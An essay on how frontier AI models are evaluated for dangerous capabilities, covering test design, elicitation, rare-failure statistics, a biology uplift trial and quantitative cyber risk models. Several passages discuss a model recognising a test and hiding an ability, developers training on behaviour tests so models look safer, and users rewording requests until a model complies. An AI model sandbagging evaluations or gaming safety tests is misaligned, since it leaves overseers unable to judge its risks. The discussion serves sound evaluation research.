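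Microsoft wants governments to build on industry's existing practices but keep control of the requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups, including Consumer Reports, are much less willing to rely on companies. In a September letter to the US Senate, they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Senator Maria Cantwell's October principles for AI legislation also include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment.

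Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable public tester with weak powers. In October it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers and how it plans to develop them with industry, but it cannot make anyone adopt them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent verification, and safety evidence before release.

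The main practical objection to these proposals is that much of what they need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection in June to an earlier proposal for a federal framework, which relied on test methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The institute expected it would take years to put them in place. If so, six months is long enough to set only provisional levels, at most. Agencies could start with cyberattack, where graded tasks and simulated networks are available, and leave the levels for loss of control open until testers can measure propensities better.

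### Whether everyone should use the same tests

Shared tests would make companies' results comparable. If one company reports that its model completed 40% of cyber tasks and another reports 60%, the difference may come from the models, the tasks or the tools. A shared test would remove much of this doubt and prevent a company from choosing the test on which its model looks safest.

A fixed test soon becomes outdated. The hardest tasks on the AI Security Institute's cyber scale were expert-level, and models began completing some of them in 2025. A law that named such a test would keep requiring it after it stopped being informative.

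Developers may also train for a fixed test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a biology test, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the company may add unnecessary safeguards. Training on a test of behaviour is more worrying because it can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, and its developer trains it on half of the test scenarios until it never misbehaves in those. The test now gives a rate of 5%, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it wasn't trained on.

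Laboratories that use the same test also share its blind spots. If a method has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, a second laboratory that repeats it may well miss the same ability. Two methods that each have a 30% chance of missing it, and that fail independently, would both miss it only 9% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking by different methods as one purpose of outside assessment, since testers who choose their own methods can show whether a developer's conclusions hold up.

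DO-178C avoids some of these problems because it sets objectives and leaves developers to write the tests. AI rules could do the same by specifying the threat scenario, the kind of user to simulate, the minimum elicitation effort and what the report must contain. A public body could keep a common set of tasks secret and replace them regularly, as examination boards do, while independent assessors spend part of their time on tests of their own design. Replacing tasks makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, so the testers would need to run some older models on the new tasks.

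## What a test result shows about a threshold

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it is able to do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have elicited it. Failures are therefore weaker evidence, but developers who want to release a model mostly have to rely on them.

A result rules a threshold in if it is strong evidence that the model has reached the threshold, and rules it out if it is strong evidence that the model has not. Many results do neither, so a developer needs a policy for undecided cases. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets it treat a threshold as crossed if it cannot rule the threshold out.

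### Ruling in and ruling out

Even a success needs checking, because the model may have guessed or memorised the answer, or the grader may have made a mistake. Testers can usually find out by repeating the task and varying its details. They need more successes if the threshold requires a model to be reliable, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%.

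How much testers can learn from a model's failure on a test depends on how well they elicit the model's abilities. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it, and their test never gives a false alarm. A success then shows that the model has the ability. The table shows the probability they should assign to the model having the ability after a failure.

| Chance that the testers would bring out the ability if the model had it | Probability that the model has it after one failed test |
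|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If elicitation is weak, failing to find an ability barely changes the starting estimate of 50%. Testers therefore need to know how strong their elicitation is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model already known to have the ability. If testers can't bring the ability out of that model, their failure to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, says AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

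A high success rate on dangerous models does not by itself make a good test, because false alarms also matter. If a procedure appears to succeed on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failure divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If it appears to succeed on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, a failure lowers those odds by only a third.

A fairly easy test is often the best way to show that a model has not reached a threshold. If the model fails at something that every route to the harm requires, it has not reached the threshold, provided the testers elicited its abilities well. Passing an easy test doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, because the harder steps remain untested. Showing that requires a test much closer to the real task, which usually costs more.

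### Statistics of rare failures

For safeguards and loss of control, the important question is often how frequently a model does something. A developer might want to show that a model helps with a forbidden request less than once in 10,000 times when the only evidence is a run of tests without a failure.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. Thus 300 trials without a failure support a claim of "below 1%", but a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

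| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests find no failure | Clean trials needed to support a lower rate | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 10 |

A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses would therefore usually not appear in 1,000 tests but would occur about 100 times in a million uses. The last column is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same formula and warns that it assumes independent uses under fixed conditions. That assumption fails when someone keeps rewording a request until the model complies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that real use often involves orders of magnitude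 more queries than testing, so tests can miss failures even when the test questions closely resemble real ones.

Clean results are still useful for common failures. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public benchmark. A clean run on that set shifts the odds toward a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A developer can do this calculation before testing to see whether the test could support the claim it wants to make.

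The 520 prompts may also amount to fewer than 520 independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each request has 25 versions and the results for those versions have a modest correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's formula the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

The result also depends on what the developer counts. Kaur's example is the published report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, took five responses to each, and found a harmful response to four of the prompts. This is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate users would experience.

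Test results are even harder to interpret for AI agents that work through many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that a test record with no successes puts an upper limit on the risk from such an agent only if analysts also model how far each failure sets the agent back. Suppose an attack has five steps and the agent succeeds at each 20% of the time. If one failure ends the attempt, the agent completes the whole attack about once in 3,000 tries, so 300 test runs would probably all fail. If it can save its progress and try each step up to ten times, it succeeds 57% of the time, which the 300 failed runs would not reveal.

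### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Testing a program for the reliability that aviation requires is impractical, even with many copies running at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that, for a program that just met this requirement, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000.

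Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as engineers find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They applied this to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

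The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. The reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, which Butler and Finelli say no experiment can confirm at such low failure rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

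Time is less of an obstacle for a language model than for an aircraft, because testers can run thousands of copies at once. If each trial cost one cent, the three billion failure-free trials needed to bound the failure rate at one in a billion would cost $30 million. A person or program must also judge every answer, and a grader that misses one failure in ten would make the failure rate look lower than it is. Trials of agents cost far more. If each cost $100, establishing a bound of even 1 in 10,000 would cost $3 million.

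Developers who use several layers of safeguards face the same problem with independence. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each pass 3,000 tests without a failure, so the upper bound on each one's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is around one in a million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a bound for cases where the same unusual wording can defeat both, and it depends only on the total number of tests. For 6,000 tests it is 1 in 2,000, no better than the bound from testing the combined system 6,000 times.

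### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory shows how hard it can be to determine whether a threshold has been crossed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

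The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone received a general lesson in using AI before the random assignment. They then worked alone, with an objective for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

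The five tasks used harmless materials to represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be success at all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
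| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63%, but the researchers did not correct for analysing several tasks.

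After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model makes better use of the data than the main comparison does, but it relies on more assumptions, including that results on one task are informative about another.

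### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "no effect"

The main result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Nine of the 153 people succeeded, so chance alone could have hidden a considerable benefit, and the result does not show that the models made no difference.

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. With 76 people in each group, a 6.6% success rate without AI and a one-sided test, the trial had 80% power to detect a threefold increase in the success rate, to about 20%, or 15 people succeeding instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, so it would have missed an improvement of that size nearly two times in three.

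The study was weaker than the researchers had planned because the tasks were much harder for beginners than anyone had predicted. When choosing the study's size, the researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%.

How much the trial shows about a threshold depends on where the threshold is. The invented scenario used earlier to derive a capability threshold had a tolerable uplift of 1.5. The trial's interval extends well above and well below 1.5, so the trial doesn't show whether the uplift is over that threshold. The researchers would have needed roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 1.5 from the same starting rate. A threshold of 3 is just above the interval, so the trial gives fair evidence that the uplift is below it, at least for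 these models, users and tasks.

The tasks also differed from a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of completing one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since a determined person might have better tools and more practice with AI.

### What later models change

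In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and did the analysis with the research institute RAND. They focused on molecular cloning, the one task at which the AI group did worse.

The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen suitable materials and that only 12 then succeeded, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of them had also requested unsuitable materials and then used those. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and bad advice from the models explained more of the failures than the original analysis had suggested.

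This matters because newer models give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. Suppose a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is generous, because the 29 who had a good plan may also have been the more capable participants. Finding the real figure would require a new trial.

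Uplift can change quickly in other fields too. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was programming, so the figure does not carry over to laboratory work, but it shows why any report of a trial's result should include its date and the models used. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were already several months behind the best available.

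### What can make a result misleading

A larger sample would have narrowed the intervals in the laboratory trial, but some errors remain however many people or prompts a study includes. The most common is probably weak elicitation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult computer-based biology problems, some with AI models and some without. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. Such a study measures what beginners achieve now and may understate what they could achieve with practice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful, so more use alone may not improve results.

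Elicitation can be weak even when no human is involved. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents met only about 41% of the marking criteria, but a one-sentence hint showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A tester who saw only the first score might rule out an ability that a slightly better-informed user could elicit.

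Leaked test questions can distort a result in either direction. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that memorisation explains the recent success of general-purpose models at predicting protein structures. If so, their scores on known proteins are a poor guide to their performance on new ones.

When a test compares people with and without AI, a leak can instead hide uplift. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two of the tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one test early and asked people not to look up answers to the other. Suppose beginners would answer 10% of questions correctly without AI and 40% with it, a fourfold uplift. If everyone can also find the answers to a tenth of the questions online, the scores become 19% and 46%, and the measured uplift falls to 2.4-fold.

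Some benchmarks are saturated, with the best models already scoring near the top. According to a co-author of the laboratory trial writing for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, so a model twice as useful could overtake only the remaining 6%. Such a test was once good for ruling out that a model had reached a threshold, since a model that couldn't answer the questions was unlikely to be much help. Once models pass the test, it can no longer rule this out, and passing doesn't show that they have reached the threshold if the real obstacle is laboratory work.

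The same generation of models can appear much more helpful on a benchmark than on a real task. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The pooled estimate from the laboratory was 1.42. The studies used different people and measured different things, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but a developer relying only on the computer-based tasks would probably have overestimated how much the models helped in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests that the gap arises partly because existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

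Tests of harmful requests have a similar gap. Kaur compared two public sets of test requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent attackers. Still, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kind of request that the testers used. Applying that bound to real use requires a separate argument that real requests are like the test requests, and the bound doesn't cover scenarios that nobody tested.

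Finally, a model may recognise a test and hold back. Kaur points out that this undermines the positive control, because testers may bring an ability out of a cooperative reference model far more easily than out of one that is hiding it. Suppose again that a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and that testers would normally bring it out 90% of the time. One test that doesn't bring it out should lower the probability that the model has it to 9%. If there is also an even chance that a model with the ability would hide it in every test, one such result lowers the probability only to 35%. Further tests with the same result can never lower it below 33%, because repeating the tests doesn't show whether the model is hiding the ability. To lower it further, the developer needs other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in training and everyday use.

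## Estimating risk from test results

A test can show that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but a risk limit concerns attacks, deaths or money. To compare the score with the limit, someone has to estimate how much harm a model with that score would add. AI companies usually avoid making this estimate by comparing the score with a capability threshold instead. A few research groups have tried to make it, mostly by splitting a threat scenario into steps small enough to judge one at a time.

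### From steps to a yearly loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They estimate all four with and without AI, because a model may change one and not another. For instance, it might draw more people into crime without making any of them more skilful.

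If an attack needs every step to succeed, analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step worked. If either of two independent methods is enough for a step, analysts multiply the methods' chances of failure and subtract the result from one. If the methods work 10% and 12% of the time, the step's chance of success is 1 − (0.90 × 0.88), or about 21%.

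The table splits the success rate in the earlier ransomware example into three steps with invented numbers.

| Input | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| Break into the firm's network | 20% | 25% | 1.25 times |
| Reach the important files | 25% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| Lock files that the firm cannot restore | 40% | 40% | None |
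| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| **Expected loss a year** | **$2 million** | **$8 million** | **4 times** |

Most of the improvement in the success rate comes from the second step, so a developer might concentrate its safeguards there. The third step depends on the firm's backups, which the model does not affect. Better backups would still help, since halving the probability of the third step would halve the loss.

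### Replacing each number with a range

All the figures in the "with the model" column are guesses. Suppose the analysts are 90% confident that each true value lies in the range below.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty | Range for the yearly loss if analysts knew this input exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 500 to 8,000 | 49% | $1.9 million to $33 million |
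| Break in | 25% | 15% to 42% | 7% | $1.2 million to $54 million |
| Reach the files | 40% | 20% to 80% | 12% | $1.3 million to $51 million |
| Lock the files | 40% | 32% to 50% | 1% | $1.1 million to $57 million |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $33,000 to $300,000 | 31% | $1.5 million to $42 million |

If the errors are independent and lognormal, the total range can be worked out by hand. The top of the range for attempts is four times the best guess, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The squares of the five logarithms found this way add up to 3.92, and the square root of that is 1.98. The yearly loss could be higher or lower than $8 million by a factor of e^1.98, or about 7.2, which gives a range from $1.1 million to $58 million.

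The number of attempts accounts for about half of the uncertainty, and tests of the model reveal little about it. Even if perfect tests established all three step probabilities, the range would narrow only to $1.4 million to $47 million. With these numbers, a developer would learn more about the harm by counting attackers more accurately than by improving the tests.

With these ranges, the $8 million estimate becomes the median loss, while the mean is about $16.5 million, because the loss can exceed $8 million by much more than it can fall below it. Multiplying best guesses therefore understates the expected loss when the inputs are this uncertain.

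Analysts usually do this with a computer method called Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of results. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each round from a single expert's ranges, which preserves any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about every input. For probabilities they use beta distributions, which, unlike lognormal distributions, cannot exceed 100%.

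### Bayesian networks

The calculation so far treats the steps as unrelated, but a model that is good at breaking into networks is probably also good at finding files. A Bayesian network can represent this connection. Each node is a variable with several possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second.

Suppose the ransomware network has an extra node for the model's skill, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong model, criminals succeed at the first two steps 30% and 50% of the time, and with a weak one 20% and 30%. The third step succeeds 40% of the time in both cases. An attempt therefore succeeds 6% of the time with a strong model and 2.4% with a weak one. The average is 4.2%, slightly above the 4% in the first table, because the success rates of the first two steps now rise and fall together.

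Testers then give the model a simulated attack that 80% of strong models and 20% of weak ones can complete, and it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 80%. The success rate becomes (0.8 × 6%) + (0.2 × 2.4%), or about 5.3%, and the expected yearly loss rises from $8.4 million to $10.6 million. If the model had failed, the expected loss would have fallen to $6.2 million. Investigators can also use the network to infer the model's strength from a real attack. If they learn that one attack with the model succeeded, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 71%.

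Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend such networks for cyber risk and use phishing as their case study. Their sample network connects variables such as the model's command of language and the quality of email filters to one outcome, whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also list the evidence that could inform each part of a network. For example, capability tests and attempts to get around a model's refusals could help estimate how convincing its messages are, and historical records could help estimate the number of attacks.

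When data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of employees would open a certain kind of email, and analysts give this estimate the weight of 20 cases. A study then finds that 50 of 100 employees open it. The combined estimate is (6 + 50) ÷ 120, or 47%. With a weight of 200 cases, the combined estimate would be 37%, so the choice of weight can matter as much as the data.

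The case study describes an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for human experts and far above the 12% for traditional phishing. The same researchers found that a Claude model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. The case study also cites an industry group's count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

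However, Jackson and colleagues do not combine these measurements into an estimate of the risk from any particular model. The click rate could inform one node, but the figure for the rise in attacks since 2020 does not separate out the share caused by AI. They acknowledge that the field still has no standard way to turn test results into probabilities, which is the step a developer most needs.

### Asking experts what a score means

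One way to fill this gap is to ask specialists directly. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, using a set of 40 hacking puzzles called Cybench. Each puzzle's difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles that had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

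For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts assumed that it was the hardest one a language model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. They started from a 25% probability of success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

The online workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and then revised it. The researchers invited 20 people, and seven answered every question. Two of the seven had misread what was asked, so their answers were excluded. The table shows the average of the other five experts' final answers.

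| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%. The experts disagreed much more about stronger models. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that success on neat, isolated puzzles was a poor guide to whether a model could help with the messy work of building real malware.

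For the hardest puzzle, Group A estimated the uplift at this step at about 2.9 and Group B at 1.5. If a company could tolerate an uplift of 2, the groups would disagree about whether the model exceeded that threshold. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this, because both groups accepted the score and disagreed about what it implied. A trial comparing how people perform with and without the model would be more informative.

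### Nine models of cyberattack

The same research group, SaferAI, later applied the method to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and measured harm in dollars a year.

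Of the 43 experts the researchers approached, nine estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. This took so long that the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts for the other eight scenarios.

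In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further when the researchers assumed that AI could complete every task in the two benchmarks they used. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the estimates based on that assumption are probably more relevant now.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed the rare high values that had been pulling the average up. An estimate of mean harm can therefore fall even if the experts don't think the typical attack has become less harmful.

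Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Once the program multiplied everything together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are probably too low.

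The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew when they considered stronger AI. Similarly, most of the uncertainty in the worked example came from attempts and losses. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Across the nine scenarios, though, all four kinds of input contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, so a better estimate of the number of attackers would not be enough by itself.

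### The risk assessment workbook

Each of these scenarios covers one kind of attacker, target and method, and together they do not add up to the total risk of cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators covers many more hazards in less detail. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

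To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, the assessor multiplies three probabilities: that the model has the ability, that someone misuses the ability if the model has it, and that the misuse causes harm if it occurs. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is one in 1,000. The assessor assigns this result to one of the workbook's broad likelihood bands, then uses a matrix to combine that band with a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and get one of ten risk levels.

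The workbook collects these levels in a report card. Assessors are meant to move back and forth between theory and testing. For example, they would identify a possible route to unauthorised access, test it, and use the result to correct their estimate for that route.

Small errors in a probability estimate usually don't change its band. If each band covers a factor of ten, with a boundary at one in 1,000, estimates of one in 2,000 and one in 5,000 belong in the same band. But one in 900 and one in 1,100 belong in different bands, although nobody could tell them apart in practice. Three broad probabilities also give less guidance about which step of an attack to block than a detailed model does.

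Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology paper that such a systematic search for hazards may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The two approaches could be combined by using the workbook to choose the few scenarios that deserve months of experts' time.

### Objections to the numbers

#### Experts influence one another

In the malware workshop, for example, one member of Group A first estimated 40% on the four-hour puzzle, while two colleagues estimated 55% and 60%. After the discussion, the first expert's estimate rose to 55%. The two groups' average estimates were about five percentage points apart on the easiest puzzle, before any discussion, and 34 points apart by the hardest. Discussion may have pushed the groups in different directions, but harder puzzles would also have widened any disagreement that already existed.

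Changing an estimate after hearing a good argument is also reasonable, and the discussion was meant to share evidence, not to reach a consensus. The researchers recorded every estimate before and after the discussion, so readers can see who changed theirs. The order of the puzzles may also have biased the estimates, since some participants felt pressure to raise theirs each time.

Experts can also anchor on figures that the researchers give them. To check for this, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and smaller, unintentional errors are harder to spot.

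#### Nobody knows how accurate the experts are

Experts on AI-enabled attacks have had very little feedback on their forecasts, unlike weather forecasters, who get it daily. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners was a rare chance to check a forecast. The surveyed specialists and forecasters overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold, but their forecasts implied an uplift of about 2.3, which was within the trial's very wide interval.

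Researchers could build a track record by publishing forecasts before each new trial, as Murray and colleagues hope to do. They also suggest checking forecasts against security firms' records. One of their models predicts that once AI can complete every task in BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, ransomware groups will make substantially more attacks that both lock files and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice.

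Even if a risk model's predictions closely matched the attack records of 2026, the match would be hard to interpret, because AI models, attackers and defences are all changing at once. If recorded attacks doubled, the cause might be better AI, higher ransoms or more complete reporting. A clear failure would be more informative. If the risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures showed no change, that would be a good reason to revise it.

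#### Attackers and defenders adapt

The ransomware gang Cl0p used to both lock and steal its victims' files, but now it increasingly only steals them. A gang that does so can skip the third step in the worked example, and better backups do little to protect its victims. The scenario itself is out of date, so changing a probability would not correct the estimate. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend regularly reviewing a network's structure as well as its numbers.

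The nine cyber risk models leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They are also based on attackers having full access to an AI model's abilities, so they may overstate the harm from a well-protected one. The researchers propose multiplying the estimated added harm by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that probability were 30% in the worked example, the added yearly losses would fall from $6 million to $1.8 million, assuming that attackers who fail to get access do no more damage than they would have done without the AI model.

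#### Precise figures can mislead

People may mistake an estimate of $8 million for a measurement and repeat it without the range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. One remedy is to report the chance of exceeding a stated amount. In the worked example, the expected yearly loss has about a 22% chance of being above $20 million, which a company could compare directly with a risk limit.

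But the ranges are judgements too. An expert who disagrees with most colleagues should usually give a wider range, yet in the ransomware study the correlation between disagreement and range width averaged only 0.38 across the nine experts, varying from 0.08 to 0.8. The ranges also describe uncertainty about average harm, so they may not cover a rare attack that does far more damage than usual. Nor do they account for weak elicitation.

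Without numerical estimates, risk assessments usually rely on a phrase such as "significantly increases risk", which is no more accurate and much harder to prove wrong. Numbers also let two people who disagree about a total find the input responsible. Participants in the malware workshop, for example, traced a large disagreement to the value of puzzles as evidence. This is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it does not justify using them to determine whether a model is released.

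Rough numbers are most useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard would halve the number of attempts, reducing the $8 million loss to $4 million, and another would cut the chance of reaching the files by a quarter, reducing the loss to $6 million. If there were really ten times as many attempts, the losses would be $40 million and $60 million, and the first safeguard would still be better. The comparison could be wrong only if the analysts have misjudged what the safeguards do.

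Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost is harder. If the first safeguard costs $2 million a year, it pays for itself when the loss is $8 million, because it saves $4 million. At the bottom of the range, where the loss is $1.1 million, it saves only $550,000, which is less than it costs.

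## How much of a hazard class the tests cover

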